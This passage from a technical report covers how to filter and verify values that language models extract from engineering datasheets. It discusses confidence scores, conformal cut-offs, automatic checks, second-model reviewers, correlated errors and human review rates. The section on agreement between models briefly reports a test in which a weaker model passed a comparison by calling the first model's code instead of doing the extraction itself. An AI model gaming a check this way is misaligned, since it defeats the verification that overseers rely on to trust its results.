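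An owner who has a fixed error limit instead of a price for each error can still use a cut-off. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that accepting the values with the lowest probability of error is the best policy for three aims: minimising total cost, accepting as many values as possible within an error limit, and making as few errors as possible at a fixed coverage.

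A limit on the average error rate allows some values whose own chance of being wrong exceeds it. If 900 part numbers each have a 0.5 percent chance of being wrong and another 100 each have a 5.5 percent chance, the average is 1 percent, so the system can accept all 1,000 under a 1 percent limit.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities of error are wrong, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class of data. In the valve register, that would mean a cut-off for each field.

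### How sharp the filter has to be

The required quality of the score follows from the odds that a value is correct. At 56 percent accuracy, the odds are 56 to 44, or 1.27 to 1. A filter changes the odds like this:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (share of correct values that pass ÷ share of wrong values that pass)

An accuracy of 99.9 percent means odds of 999 to 1. To reach those odds from 1.27 to 1, the filter has to be about 785 times as likely to pass a correct value as a wrong one (999 ÷ 1.27). The table gives this factor for other starting points and targets.

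| Accuracy before filtering | Factor to reach 99% | Factor to reach 99.9% | Factor to reach 99.999% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 78 | 785 | about 79,000 |
| 95% | 5.2 | 53 | about 5,300 |
| 99% | no filter needed | 10 | about 1,000 |

At 56 percent accuracy, 5,600 of 10,000 values are right and 4,400 are wrong. To achieve a factor of 785, a filter that accepts half of the correct values can accept only about three of the wrong ones.

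Even a perfect filter has to refer a minimum share of the values. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum as

(error rate − limit) ÷ (1 − limit)

This minimum is the share referred when every referred value is wrong, so reviewers spend no time on correct ones. If 44 percent of values are wrong and the limit is 0.1 percent, the minimum is about 44 percent. If 5 percent are wrong, it is 4.9 percent. Kotte compared the formula with results from several models and datasets in 159 cases where the error rate was above the limit, and no method referred less than the minimum.

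Low overall accuracy therefore doesn't rule out automatic acceptance. A system that is right 56 percent of the time could in principle supply more than half of its values without review. But its filter would have to be far better at separating correct values from wrong ones than the filter for a system that is right 95 or 99 percent of the time.

### When a system decides for itself

The crudest filter is to accept a value whenever the system answers and refer the question to a reviewer when it abstains. The building-model study shows that this can work badly. The version of GLM 4.7 that had only one attempt abstained on 43.0 to 55.1 percent of the questions, depending on what extra help it received. Even so, Hellin and colleagues found that only 42.6 percent of the answers it did give passed the four scoring criteria, compared with 60.1 percent for the version that could run code repeatedly.

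The single-attempt version did worse even though, as Hellin and colleagues point out, abstaining had left it with the easier questions. It declined more than three-quarters of the geometric calculations, probably because the file did not state the values directly. When it did find a value, it had little way of recognising that it was the wrong one. A high referral rate therefore does not show that the accepted answers are good.

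### Four kinds of score

A numerical score gives the engineer a cut-off to adjust. The four common kinds are:

- Stated confidence: the prompt asks the model how sure it is of each value, for example from 0 to 100.
- Token probabilities: a language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and computes a probability for each one. The score is usually an average over the tokens in the value.
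- Agreement across repeated runs: the system reads the document several times, and the score is the share of runs that give the same value.
- A trained scorer: a separate, smaller program learns from values that people have already marked right or wrong. It can combine the other scores with evidence from the page, such as how sharp the print is.

Researchers often compare scores by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026), which is separate from the parts-diagram study, tested all four kinds of score on 267 invoice fields that GPT-4o had read. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the four at the Singapore bank OCBC, with two newer models and three collections of invoices and order forms.

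| Score | AUC in Kumar | AUC in Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.69 | 0.55 to 0.74 |
| Token probabilities | 0.71 | not tested |
| Agreement across five runs | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.73 |
| Trained scorer | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.996 |

Repeated runs did poorly because they only reveal errors that vary between runs. Jin and colleagues found that for many errors, the model returned the same wrong value every time. Five runs also produce only a few distinct scores, which limits the choice of cut-off.

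Token probabilities can miss errors introduced by the scan. If a scan has turned a 5 into an S, a model can copy the S and give it a high probability. In Kumar's tests, a scorer trained only on signals from text-recognition software, such as how clearly it could read the value, did slightly better than one trained only on token probabilities (0.896 against 0.880). *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026) also notes that Anthropic's models and some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google don't provide token probabilities.

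The usefulness of stated confidence varies greatly between models. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured an AUC of 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5 on shop receipts but only 0.610 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which used 13 different confidence values. A confidence filter that works with one model may therefore fail when a firm switches to another.

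OCBC's trained scorer scores each value on whether the print is legible, whether the value is where that field normally appears in similar documents, and whether a second model agrees. In one case, a model entered a document's print time as its issue date with a confidence of 0.94, while the trained scorer gave that entry 0.08. Copying a back pressure into the set-pressure field would be the same kind of mistake.

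This kind of scorer needs labelled examples, and it is weakest on layouts that are missing from them. A bank can train one on years of approved invoices, but the owner of 1,000 valve datasheets would first have to pay people to label a large share of them.

### Calibration

A score can rank values well without being calibrated. With a calibrated score, for example, about 90 percent of the values scored 0.9 are correct. Kumar's trained scorer ranked values best of the four, but its scores differed from the actual share of correct values by 0.20 on average. A simple correction, fitted on separate data, reduced the gap to 0.03 and left the ranking almost unchanged.

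Language models' confidence is often far from calibrated. Kotte tested six models on tasks such as extracting names, answering questions and filling in records. Average confidence was between 74 and 97 percent, while error rates ranged from 3 to 80 percent. Whether models are overconfident or underconfident can also depend on the type of document. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) reports that models were underconfident on structured drug labels and overconfident on free-text radiology reports.

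A default confidence cut-off is not a reliable guide to accuracy until somebody has tested it. *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026) describes an insurance prototype that filters out extractions with a confidence below 0.7. Depending on the model and the document, the values that pass could be nearly all correct or mostly wrong.

### How much a filter can accept

Jin and colleagues also measured coverage, the share of fields that a system could accept using a given score while staying within an error limit. They used invoices, on which the models got 52 to 64 percent of fields right. That is close to the 56 percent for building models, although invoices are a different kind of source. The table shows the coverage for each score.

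| Documents | Fields correct before filtering | Stated confidence, 10% limit | Trained scorer and second model, 10% limit | Trained scorer and second model, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 52 to 54% | 0.1 to 1.6% | 49% | 28% |
| Artificial invoices | 60 to 64% | 0.1 to 7.0% | 72% | 68% |
| Advertising orders | 63 to 64% | 0.1 to 2.9% | 71% | 41% |

When the system relied on agreement across five runs, it never accepted more than 0.4 percent of fields automatically at the 10 percent limit. The trained scorer made automatic acceptance possible, after it had been almost useless with the simpler scores. When the two models disagreed, the system kept the value with the higher score, so it could accept more fields than either model alone had extracted correctly.

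These error limits are still much too loose for most safety work. Reaching 95 percent accuracy from these starting points means multiplying the odds of a correct value by only about 11 to 18, but going from 56 to 99.9 percent means multiplying them by 785. When the error limit fell from 10 to 5 percent, the real invoices and the advertising orders lost the largest share of the coverage they had at 10 percent. The real invoices were the most varied of the three collections.

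Simple arithmetic shows that some published coverage figures are wrong. Kumar reports 99.1 percent accuracy at 80 percent coverage on a test set where 73.3 percent of the fields were right. Even a perfect filter that accepted 80 percent of those fields would reach at most 92 percent accuracy (73.3 ÷ 80), so the reported figure must be a mistake.

### A cut-off with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods choose a cut-off from the errors in a checked sample and attach a guarantee to it. They don't require the score to be calibrated. A poor score makes them accept fewer values, but doesn't by itself break the guarantee. Gurram describes a simple version, closely related to a method called conformal risk control:

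1. Set the error limit, and collect a random sample of documents like those the system will read.
2. Use some of the documents to build the score, and set the others aside for choosing the cut-off.
3. Run the frozen system on the documents set aside, and have people mark every value right or wrong.
4. For each possible cut-off, count the accepted values, *n*, and the wrong ones among them, *k*. Calculate (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1).
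5. Use the lowest cut-off for which the result is within the limit. If there isn't one, refer everything.

The extra 1 counts the next accepted value as an error, which makes the rule cautious when the sample is small. Suppose the part-number table at the start of this section came from such a sample and the limit is 1 percent. At a cut-off of 0.95, the calculation gives 8 ÷ 701, or 1.14 percent, which is over the limit, but at 0.99 it gives 3 ÷ 401, or 0.75 percent. The owner would use 0.99 and expect to accept about 40 percent of new part numbers.

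The guarantee is that if many owners followed these steps, each with a new sample, their average error rate among accepted values would be within the limit, provided that the new documents resembled the sample. Any one owner's error rate could still exceed the limit.

Gurram tested this with 13,859 fields that Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted from 800 receipts. The model had extracted 49.0 percent of the fields correctly. He split the receipts at random 40 times, each time using half to set the cut-off and half to test it. With a 10 percent limit, the system accepted 31.8 percent of fields. The average error rate was 9.6 percent, within the limit, but the rate exceeded 10 percent in 19 of the 40 splits. With a 5 percent limit, a slightly simpler scorer accepted only 12.4 percent of fields.

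Three people then checked 149 of the fields accepted under the 10 percent limit and found two errors (1.3 percent). The automatic marking had been too strict, because about a fifth of the receipt fields it had counted as errors were correct. Strict marking makes the cut-off safer than necessary, but an answer key that misses errors would make it too low.

An owner who needs a stronger guarantee than one that holds on average can use Learn-then-Test. For each cut-off, the method calculates how likely the sample would be to contain as few errors as it does if the true error rate were above the limit. It accepts a cut-off only if that probability is small, after allowing for the number of cut-offs tried. The owner can then say, for example, with 90 percent confidence that the error rate among accepted values is at most 10 percent.

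This greatly reduces coverage. On the same receipts, the stricter method accepted 17.1 percent of fields. Allowing for the clustering of errors within documents reduced this to 14.0 percent. When Gurram treated each receipt, rather than each field, as one piece of evidence, average coverage fell to 6.0 percent, and the method accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits.

The part-number example would fail the stricter test too. At the cut-off of 0.99, 400 values were accepted and two of them were wrong. With two errors, the test in the previous section requires at least 628 values to show an error rate of no more than 1 in 100 with 95 percent confidence.

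*Relational Deep Dive* (2025) describes a conformal method that instead guarantees to flag a chosen share of the errors for correction. Flagging most of the errors can still leave many among the accepted values. If a system with 56 percent accuracy flagged 90 percent of its errors and none of its correct values, about 7 percent of the accepted values (440 of every 6,040) would still be wrong.

### What the guarantee leaves out

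None of these methods guarantees accuracy for an individual value or type of document. Suppose the system accepts 950 part numbers from familiar manufacturers, with an error rate of 0.5 percent, and 50 from a rare one, with an error rate of 10 percent. The overall error rate is just under 1 percent, so the system meets a 1 percent limit even though one in ten of the rare manufacturer's part numbers is wrong.

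The owner can set a separate cut-off for each group, but each group then needs its own checked sample. Gurram tested this with the stricter method, grouping fields by how firmly the software could locate them on the page. Grouping raised coverage on the receipts from about 9 to 17 percent, but cut it from 28 to about 15 percent on a set of easier forms, where each group had too little data.

Ordinary mistakes can also break the guarantee or sharply reduce coverage. When Gurram built a complex scorer and chose its cut-off on the same fields, coverage rose to 41.6 percent, but the error rate was 12.7 percent and exceeded the 10 percent limit in 95 percent of the splits. In another run, a software fault set one of the scorer's inputs to zero for every field. Many fields then had identical scores, and because a cut-off has to accept all tied values or none, the coverage that the stricter method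 could certify fell almost to zero.

The most serious risk is a change in the documents. Kotte set cut-offs on one dataset and applied them to another, and the error rate exceeded the 10 percent limit in 14 of 16 cases. The new datasets were much harder, with error rates of 40 to 84 percent before filtering. Datasheets from a new manufacturer could cause a milder version of this problem, so cut-offs and test results from earlier datasheets don't carry over to them.

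A score doesn't solve the shortage of test data for the set pressures. Under a limit of 1 in 100,000, the simple rule accepts nothing until the sample contains 99,999 accepted set pressures with no errors. The owner can still use the score to decide which set pressures a reviewer should check first.

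## Automatic checks on extracted values

Software can test every value in the invented valve register within seconds, including those nobody will review. The protection this gives depends on which errors the checks miss.

Suppose a datasheet gives a set pressure of 10.0 bar for a valve on a vessel with a limit of 12 bar. A system that loses the decimal point records 100 bar, and one that misreads a digit might record 11 bar. The table lists the usual checks in the order a pipeline would normally run them, and shows how each handles these two errors and two kinds of omission.

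| Check | 100 bar | 11 bar | Set pressure left blank | Whole valve left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | Misses it | Misses it | Flags it if the field is compulsory | Misses it |
| Units | Misses it | Misses it | Nothing to test | Nothing to test |
| Range of 1 to 40 bar | Flags it | Misses it | Nothing to test | Nothing to test |
| Relation to the vessel's limit | Flags it | Misses it | Nothing to test | Nothing to test |
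| Comparison with another document | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it if that document lists the valve |
| Count of expected valves | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Flags it |
| Pointer to the source | Flags it if the page has reliable text | Flags it if the page has reliable text | Nothing to test | Nothing to test |

### Format, units and ranges

A format check only confirms that each field holds the right type of data, so a number field accepts both 100 and 11, whichever is correct. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), nearly all the models could produce valid records, but the best got only 83.0 percent of values right from text and 67.2 percent from images.

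A unit check works best if the schema stores the number and its unit separately. Software can then reject a pressure in kilograms per hour, convert everything to bar, and refer any number without a unit to a person. It can't detect that "150 bar" should have been "150 psi", because both are valid pressures. The schema also has to say whether pressures are gauge (measured above atmospheric pressure) or absolute. A gauge pressure of 10 bar is about 11 bar absolute, so a value of 11 could be a correct absolute pressure recorded as a gauge pressure.

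A range check catches the 100 bar if every valve at the plant is set between 1 and 40 bar. If the plant also has a high-pressure boiler with valves at 110 bar, a single range for the whole plant has to include 100, so the check would miss the error unless each type of service had its own range. No sensible range would catch the 11 bar, because a range that includes 10 but excludes 11 would reject many correct values on other valves.

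### Relations between fields

Some errors only show up when software compares one field with another. If a vessel's pressure limit is 12 bar, checking the extracted set pressure against that limit would flag a value of 100 bar but not 11 bar. The same check would flag 11 bar if the limit were 10.5 bar.

A failed check may also mean that the system read the datasheet correctly and the valve is set too high. The software should therefore refer the value to a person and never change it to make it pass.

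Checks on the relation between extracted values often need both a lower and an upper limit. The flow of gas through a relief valve is roughly proportional to the area of its opening multiplied by the absolute pressure. Recording a gauge pressure of 100 bar instead of 10 therefore makes the calculated flow about nine times too large (101 ÷ 11). A check that the valve can release enough gas would miss this error, but a check for implausibly large spare capacity would catch it. Recording 11 bar instead of 10 raises the calculated flow by only 9 percent, so both checks would probably miss it.

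Checks on relations can also catch a correct number attached to the wrong thing. In *AgentCAT*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that extracts catalyst data from chemical engineering papers. When they tried the general-purpose model Grok-3 on one paper, it recorded 131 micromoles per gram as the density of a group of molecules formed during the reaction, but the paper gave that figure for the acid sites on the catalyst. The number and unit were right, so only a rule about which materials can have such a property would catch the mistake.

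Piping diagrams allow similar rules. For example, Zhu and colleagues note that a pump needs a suction and a discharge connection, and that instruments connect through signal lines. These rules catch connections that make no engineering sense, but they miss a plausible connection to the wrong vessel.

### Comparison across documents

The set pressure may also appear on the piping diagram or in the equipment list. If either gives 10 bar, a simple comparison catches both 100 bar and 11 bar. This is the only check in the table that flags 11 bar even when the datasheet is a poor scan.

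The equipment list can catch extraction errors even if somebody typed it from the same datasheet, because it still has 10 where the system extracted 11. It can't reveal a mistake in the datasheet itself, and a list generated from the extracted register would catch neither kind of error. The same model should preferably not read both documents, because it could make the same mistake twice.

A mismatch between two documents doesn't show which is right. One may be an older revision, in which case the check has found a real problem in the plant's records. But if staff have updated only half of the documents, the check may produce more queries than they can handle.

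Ordinary software is usually enough for the comparison. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) gave language models a registry of amendments and asked them to review answers about 14 clauses, including some answers with planted faults. The models were no better at distinguishing good answers from bad ones than a plain lookup in the same registry, even when the registry was missing some entries.

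### Counts and missing values

Most checks catch wrong values better than missing ones because they need a value to test, and a blank passes wherever the schema allows one. Making the field compulsory helps for set pressure, which every valve should have, but works less well for optional fields. In the earlier back-pressure example, the system left 125 fields blank, and 80 of those blanks were correct. If the field were compulsory, a person would have to review all 125 to find the 45 real omissions.

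If the system omits a valve entirely, there is no blank field to flag, so software needs an independent count from the tags on the piping diagrams. It should compare individual tags as well as totals, because two missing valves and two duplicates would leave the total unchanged. Zhu and colleagues count missing and extra items separately when they score a diagram, so these errors don't cancel out.

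Row counts also catch extractions that stop partway through a long table. If software counts 1,200 rows in a PDF table and the system returns 400, something has gone wrong. Prompting the same model for the row count is a much weaker check, because its answer may also be 400.

### Pointers to the source

For the last check, the system records the page and exact words each value came from. Software then searches the page for those words and confirms they contain the value. An invented value should fail this check because the page has no words that state it.

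A check that the extracted number appears in the source text would miss a back pressure copied into the set-pressure field, because that number is on the page. It can also miss a misread scan, if the text-recognition software has turned "10" into "11" and the model quotes its output.

Checking that each value's quotation appears in the source can also reject correct values. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026), four models extracted debt limits from company reports, and software discarded any value whose quotation it couldn't find. All four models correctly extracted a minimum interest coverage ratio of 2:1 from a sentence that ran across a page break, but their quotations left out the page number and header that interrupted it, so the software rejected all four. When software can't find a quotation, it should therefore send the value to a person instead of discarding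 it.

### Checking a BIM model before extraction

For buildings, many of these checks can run on the model file before extraction starts. The client first writes an information requirement listing what each kind of part must have. For example, every door must have a fire rating in the standard FireRating property, chosen from a fixed list of values. buildingSMART, the organisation that maintains IFC, publishes a machine-readable format for such rules called the Information Delivery Specification. Each rule defines which parts it applies to and what information they need, and software lists every part that fails.

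This check catches door widths stored under "Breite" or "Rough Width" when the requirement specifies OverallWidth. The designer can then correct the file so that ordinary software can read the width without a language model.

The check covers only the form of the information. A door rated for 30 minutes that should be rated for 60 passes if 30 minutes is on the list. A door that the designer forgot to model also passes, so the client still needs an independent count of the doors, such as one from the door schedule.

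### A second model as reviewer

A language model can look for errors that are hard to write rules for, such as a back pressure entered in the set-pressure field. The evidence on how many of these errors it finds is mixed.

Han and Jalagam (2025), in *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models*, tested an automatic check at the document-storage company Box. One model extracted details such as the parties and dates from contracts. A grading model then received the contract, the list of fields and the extracted values, and returned a score and any corrections. The share of values that matched legal experts' labels rose from 73.3 to 80.5 percent, and from 61.1 to 76.6 percent on hard cases.

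Those figures also imply that the grading model approved many errors. It agreed with the first model on 86.3 percent of values, but the first model was right on only 73.3 percent. If each value either matches or doesn't, the two models must have agreed on a wrong value at least 13 percent of the time, which is about half of the first model's errors. An engineer who accepted every value on which they agreed would have an error rate of at least 15 percent (13.0 ÷ 86.3). Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the key, since Han and Jalagam found a few such mistakes when they read the models' reasoning.

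Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025) got a much worse result in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review*. They started with data that one person had extracted from ten documents about planning and health and a second person had checked. They then deliberately introduced 39 errors and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to compare the data with the documents, and it found two of the errors.

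The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It missed every error made by swapping two columns, which is like exchanging set pressure and back pressure. It also missed every error made by swapping rows, which is like giving one valve's data to another. It cited page numbers as evidence that the swapped entries were correct. The person who scored these results had also done the original extraction.

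The conditions were unfavourable because the model received five documents at a time, many entries were long passages of text, and the group deliberately did little to refine the prompt. By contrast, Box's grading model had a single contract and short, well-defined fields. Reviewing one datasheet at a time is closer to the Box test, but the planted errors are a better test of a reviewer because the group knew exactly which errors were there.

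Yang and colleagues report that AgentCAT's reviewing agent checked 4,398 sections of data extracted from 733 papers. It passed 82.0 percent, marked 15.3 percent as needing minor fixes and found major errors in 2.7 percent, which triggered a new extraction. They don't report any human check of these verdicts, so the 82.0 percent is a pass rate, not a measure of accuracy. Three experts scored the extracted data from 20 papers for completeness, accuracy and readability, but those scores don't show how many errors the agent missed.

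The prompt has some effect on how many errors a model finds. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models on 145 verified errors in research papers. The models found 12.1 percent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 percent when told to verify the content. Asking a model to reconsider its own work helps less. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, doing so raised the share of error-free background details by one to three percentage points for three models from 2024.

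Model reviewers also raise false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) counted 374 correct and 1,106 false findings when a model reviewed output from the same model, and 771 correct and 1,988 false when a different model did the review. About three-quarters of the findings were false in both cases. A pipeline that automatically acted on such findings could introduce more errors than it removed.

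### Agreement between models

A second model can extract the same values from the source independently, and software can compare the two results and send any disagreements to a person. The second model must not have access to the first model's answer. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) reports a test on clinical-trial rules in which a weaker model sometimes passed the comparison by calling the first model's code instead of writing its own.

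Extracted values are more accurate when different models agree on them. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* reports about 80 percent accuracy for single models extracting research data, and 94 percent where GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed. *VERDICT* (2026) compared several ways to judge programs that read drawings of chemical structures, and agreement between different programs was the best guide to which readings were correct. A program's consistency with itself was again a weaker guide. One program reproduced its own reading on 92.2 percent of images, but this was little help in telling whether the reading was correct.

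Two models often fail on the same values. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had both models extract 384 fields from surgical studies and checked the results against a key prepared by three people. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 25 fields and Gemini 3 Pro on 21, including 15 that both got wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected overlap would be about 1.4 fields (25 × 21 ÷ 384).

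The two models may have given different wrong answers on some of those fields, which a comparison would catch. The abstract also says that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1 percent of fields, but the detailed results add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3 percent. Either figure is useful only to someone who can tell which model is right.

Gun explains why agreement can't reveal shared errors. For a number such as a set pressure, each model's output can be written as

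output = true value + shared error + the model's own error

Comparing two models' outputs cannot reveal an error they share, because subtracting one output from the other removes both the true value and the shared error, leaving only the difference between the models' own errors. For example, if file-conversion software has turned "10.0 bar" into "100 bar", both models can read the converted text correctly and agree on 100 bar.

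In Gun's study, four models read the same selected passages from 15,600 company reports under the same rules, and two other models read a sample of the reports in full. These two models confirmed the debt limit in 138 of the 140 reports where all four had found one. About 5 percent of the reports where all four had found none did contain one. The four models together missed about one in eight of the reports that contained a limit.

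Gun traced all 16 of the shared misses in the main sample to the common set-up:

- In eight, the prompt didn't ask for that kind of limit.
- In five, the relevant passage wasn't in the text that the models received.
- In two, the limit was a formula and the software counted only plain numbers.
- In one, the quotation check rejected a correct answer.

The 5 percent is an estimate, because the readers were language models and Gun checked only part of their work. But the pattern fits the earlier point about missing values, because two models agree when they both leave a field blank. *From Papers to Property Tables* counts these matching blanks as agreement in its comparison of two models.

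Using models from different developers to check each other helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. More accurate models may not help either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

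Taking a vote among more models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent.

Gun's results suggest that varying the input would improve the valve register more than adding another model would. One model could read an image of the datasheet and another the converted text, using separately written prompts. A conversion error would then affect only the model reading the text.

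### The arithmetic of layered checks

Suppose two checks each miss 20 percent of errors. If they miss them independently, both miss 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that 30 percent of each check's misses have a common cause, such as a bad scan, that defeats both. Those account for 6 percent of all errors (0.3 × 0.2). The other misses, 14 percent for each check, are roughly independent, so the two checks together miss about

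0.06 + 0.14² ≈ 0.08

or 8 percent, twice as many as if they were independent. Reliability engineers use this calculation, called the beta-factor model, for backup safety equipment.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula that uses the correlation between misses, ρ. For two checks with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The average measured correlation between models' written answers was 0.25. If two models each have a miss rate of 20 percent and their misses are correlated to the same degree, the probability that both miss is 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.08, the same 8 percent.

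The common cause matters more as the number of checks grows.

| Checks, each missing 20% | Errors that all miss, if independent | Errors that all miss, if 30% of misses have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% |

If the system gets 1 percent of set pressures wrong, the checks together can miss only one error in a thousand to meet the permitted rate of 1 in 100,000. Five independent checks would meet that limit. Five checks with the common cause would still miss 6 percent of the errors, leaving 60 wrong values in every 100,000, and adding more checks of the same kind would barely help.

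An average miss rate also doesn't show which errors get through. A range check and a relation check might each catch 80 percent of errors, but if both catch the tenfold errors and miss the small ones, the second check adds nothing. The first four checks in the table at the start of this section provide no protection against the 11 bar value, so comparing it with the equipment list is more useful than all four combined.

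The owner can measure the overlap in what the checks miss by planting known errors in a copy of the register and recording which ones each check misses. The planted errors have to resemble the system's real ones, including small misreadings, swapped fields and omissions. If 500 errors are planted and each of two checks misses 20 percent, about 20 errors would get past both checks if the checks were independent, and about 40 with the common cause.

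Planted errors can't reveal a type of mistake that nobody has thought of. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes a system for labelling historical documents that addresses this by sending people a random sample of the answers on which its models agreed. The sample gives a direct estimate of the silent error rate after all the automatic checks. It has to be as large as the samples used to test the system itself, which is practical for part numbers but not for set pressures.

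## Human review and how many errors it catches

Errors that pass the automatic checks stay in the register unless a person notices them. People also miss errors, and they make their own when they extract values by hand. An engineer who insists on human review should know how often each happens, because reviewed extraction has to be compared with people's actual performance.

### How often people get values wrong

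The most extensive figures come from medical research, where staff copy patients' details into trial databases. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled the error rates in papers from 1978 to 2008. The last column applies those rates to the 1,000 set pressures in the invented valve register.

| Method | Pooled error rate | Expected wrong set pressures |
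|---|---|---|
| Finding values in patients' records | 6.57% | about 66 |
| Scanning forms with recognition software | 0.74% | about 7 |
| One person typing from a form | 0.29% | about 3 |
| Two people typing independently, with a third settling differences | 0.14% | 1 or 2 |

People made over 20 times as many errors when they had to find a value in a patient's notes as when they typed it from a completed form. An extraction system with a 5 percent error rate would make slightly fewer errors than people searching the notes, but about 17 times as many as people typing from the form. A datasheet with a familiar layout is more like the form, and a long manual is more like the notes.

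The rates are approximate. Garza and colleagues warn that different ways of counting can change an error rate by a factor of two or more, and that researchers tend to publish the lower rates.

Even the best manual method has an error rate 140 times the 1 in 100,000 permitted for set pressures. If one person typed the plant's existing register, about three of its set pressures are probably wrong. An owner who sets this limit for a machine should also apply it to the manual register.

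When extraction is harder, a second person removes only some of the errors. Tang, Wang and colleagues, in *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, had 100 people extract figures on side effects from published trials. Cross-checking reduced the error rate from 65 to 45 percent for drug trials and from 60 to 40 percent for trials of other treatments, which left about two-thirds of the faulty trials uncorrected. These rates are per trial rather than per value, so they look worse than the figures in the table.

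### How many errors a checker finds

Researchers can measure human review directly by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers find. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) gave 13 professionals and 34 students a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors. The professionals corrected 72 percent of the errors and the students 58 percent. By comparison, the model reviewer that Stewart-Evans and colleagues tested found 2 of 39 errors.

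The professionals corrected 79 percent of the faulty formulas and 68 percent of the data-entry errors, but only 17 percent of the spelling mistakes and similar slips, which most of them considered irrelevant. Reviewers therefore need to know which errors matter, such as a misspelt tag number in the valve register.

In Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet study, one planted error was a formula that compared spending with a limit of 7,000 instead of the 70,000 given in the sheet's instructions. This closely resembles a set pressure that has lost its decimal point. Nearly all the professionals examined the cell twice, but only 38 percent corrected it, compared with 58 percent of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the formula so easily that they didn't inspect it closely.

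People who notice an error don't always correct it properly. Another formula referred to the wrong cell on a different sheet. Again 38 percent of the professionals fixed it, but a further 46 percent noticed the problem and corrected it wrongly. A test of reviewers should therefore count the correct values after the review, not just the flagged errors.

Detection also depends on the kind of error. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), people find close to 90 percent of errors only when these are simple typing or pointing mistakes in short formulas. They find a far smaller share of omissions and logic errors. Comparing one set pressure with one datasheet is among the simplest kinds of check, so 90 percent is a plausible best case.

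The earlier cost calculation assumed that a reviewer would catch 90 percent of errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) describes an experiment by Panko in which individuals found 63 percent. If the reviewer caught only 63 percent, the break-even error rate for a $1 million loss would rise from about 3 to 5 in a million, which hardly affects the decision to review. But of 20 wrong values, about seven would remain instead of two, and the expected loss after review would rise from $2 million to about $7 million.

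### Adding more reviewers

If three people each miss 37 percent of errors, and their misses are independent, about 5 percent of errors will get past all three (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Real groups miss more. The last row of the table comes from an experiment on program code by Johnson and Tjahjono, reported in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007).

| Experiment | Found by one person | Expected for three, if misses were independent | Found by three |
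|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Bishop and McDaid, students | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono, program code | 23% | 54% | 44% |

The students in the middle row worked separately, and Bishop and McDaid combined their results in every possible group of three, so the shortfall can't come from one person deferring to another. As with the automatic checks, some errors were hard for everyone. A third reviewer still helps, since most of the gain in Panko's groups came from errors that individuals found difficult.

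### When one check influences the next

Reviewers miss even more errors when they know what answer to expect. Nuclear engineers have allowed for this since the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set out a method called THERP. It sorts the dependence between two human actions into five levels. *N* is the chance that the second person fails when working independently, and the method raises that chance if the first person has already made an error. The table uses *N* = 0.1, which represents a reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors when working independently.

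| Dependence | Chance that the second person also fails | With *N* = 0.1 | Errors left from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 1 or 2 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) ÷ 7 | 0.23 | 2 or 3 |
| High | (1 + *N*) ÷ 2 | 0.55 | 5 or 6 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 10 |

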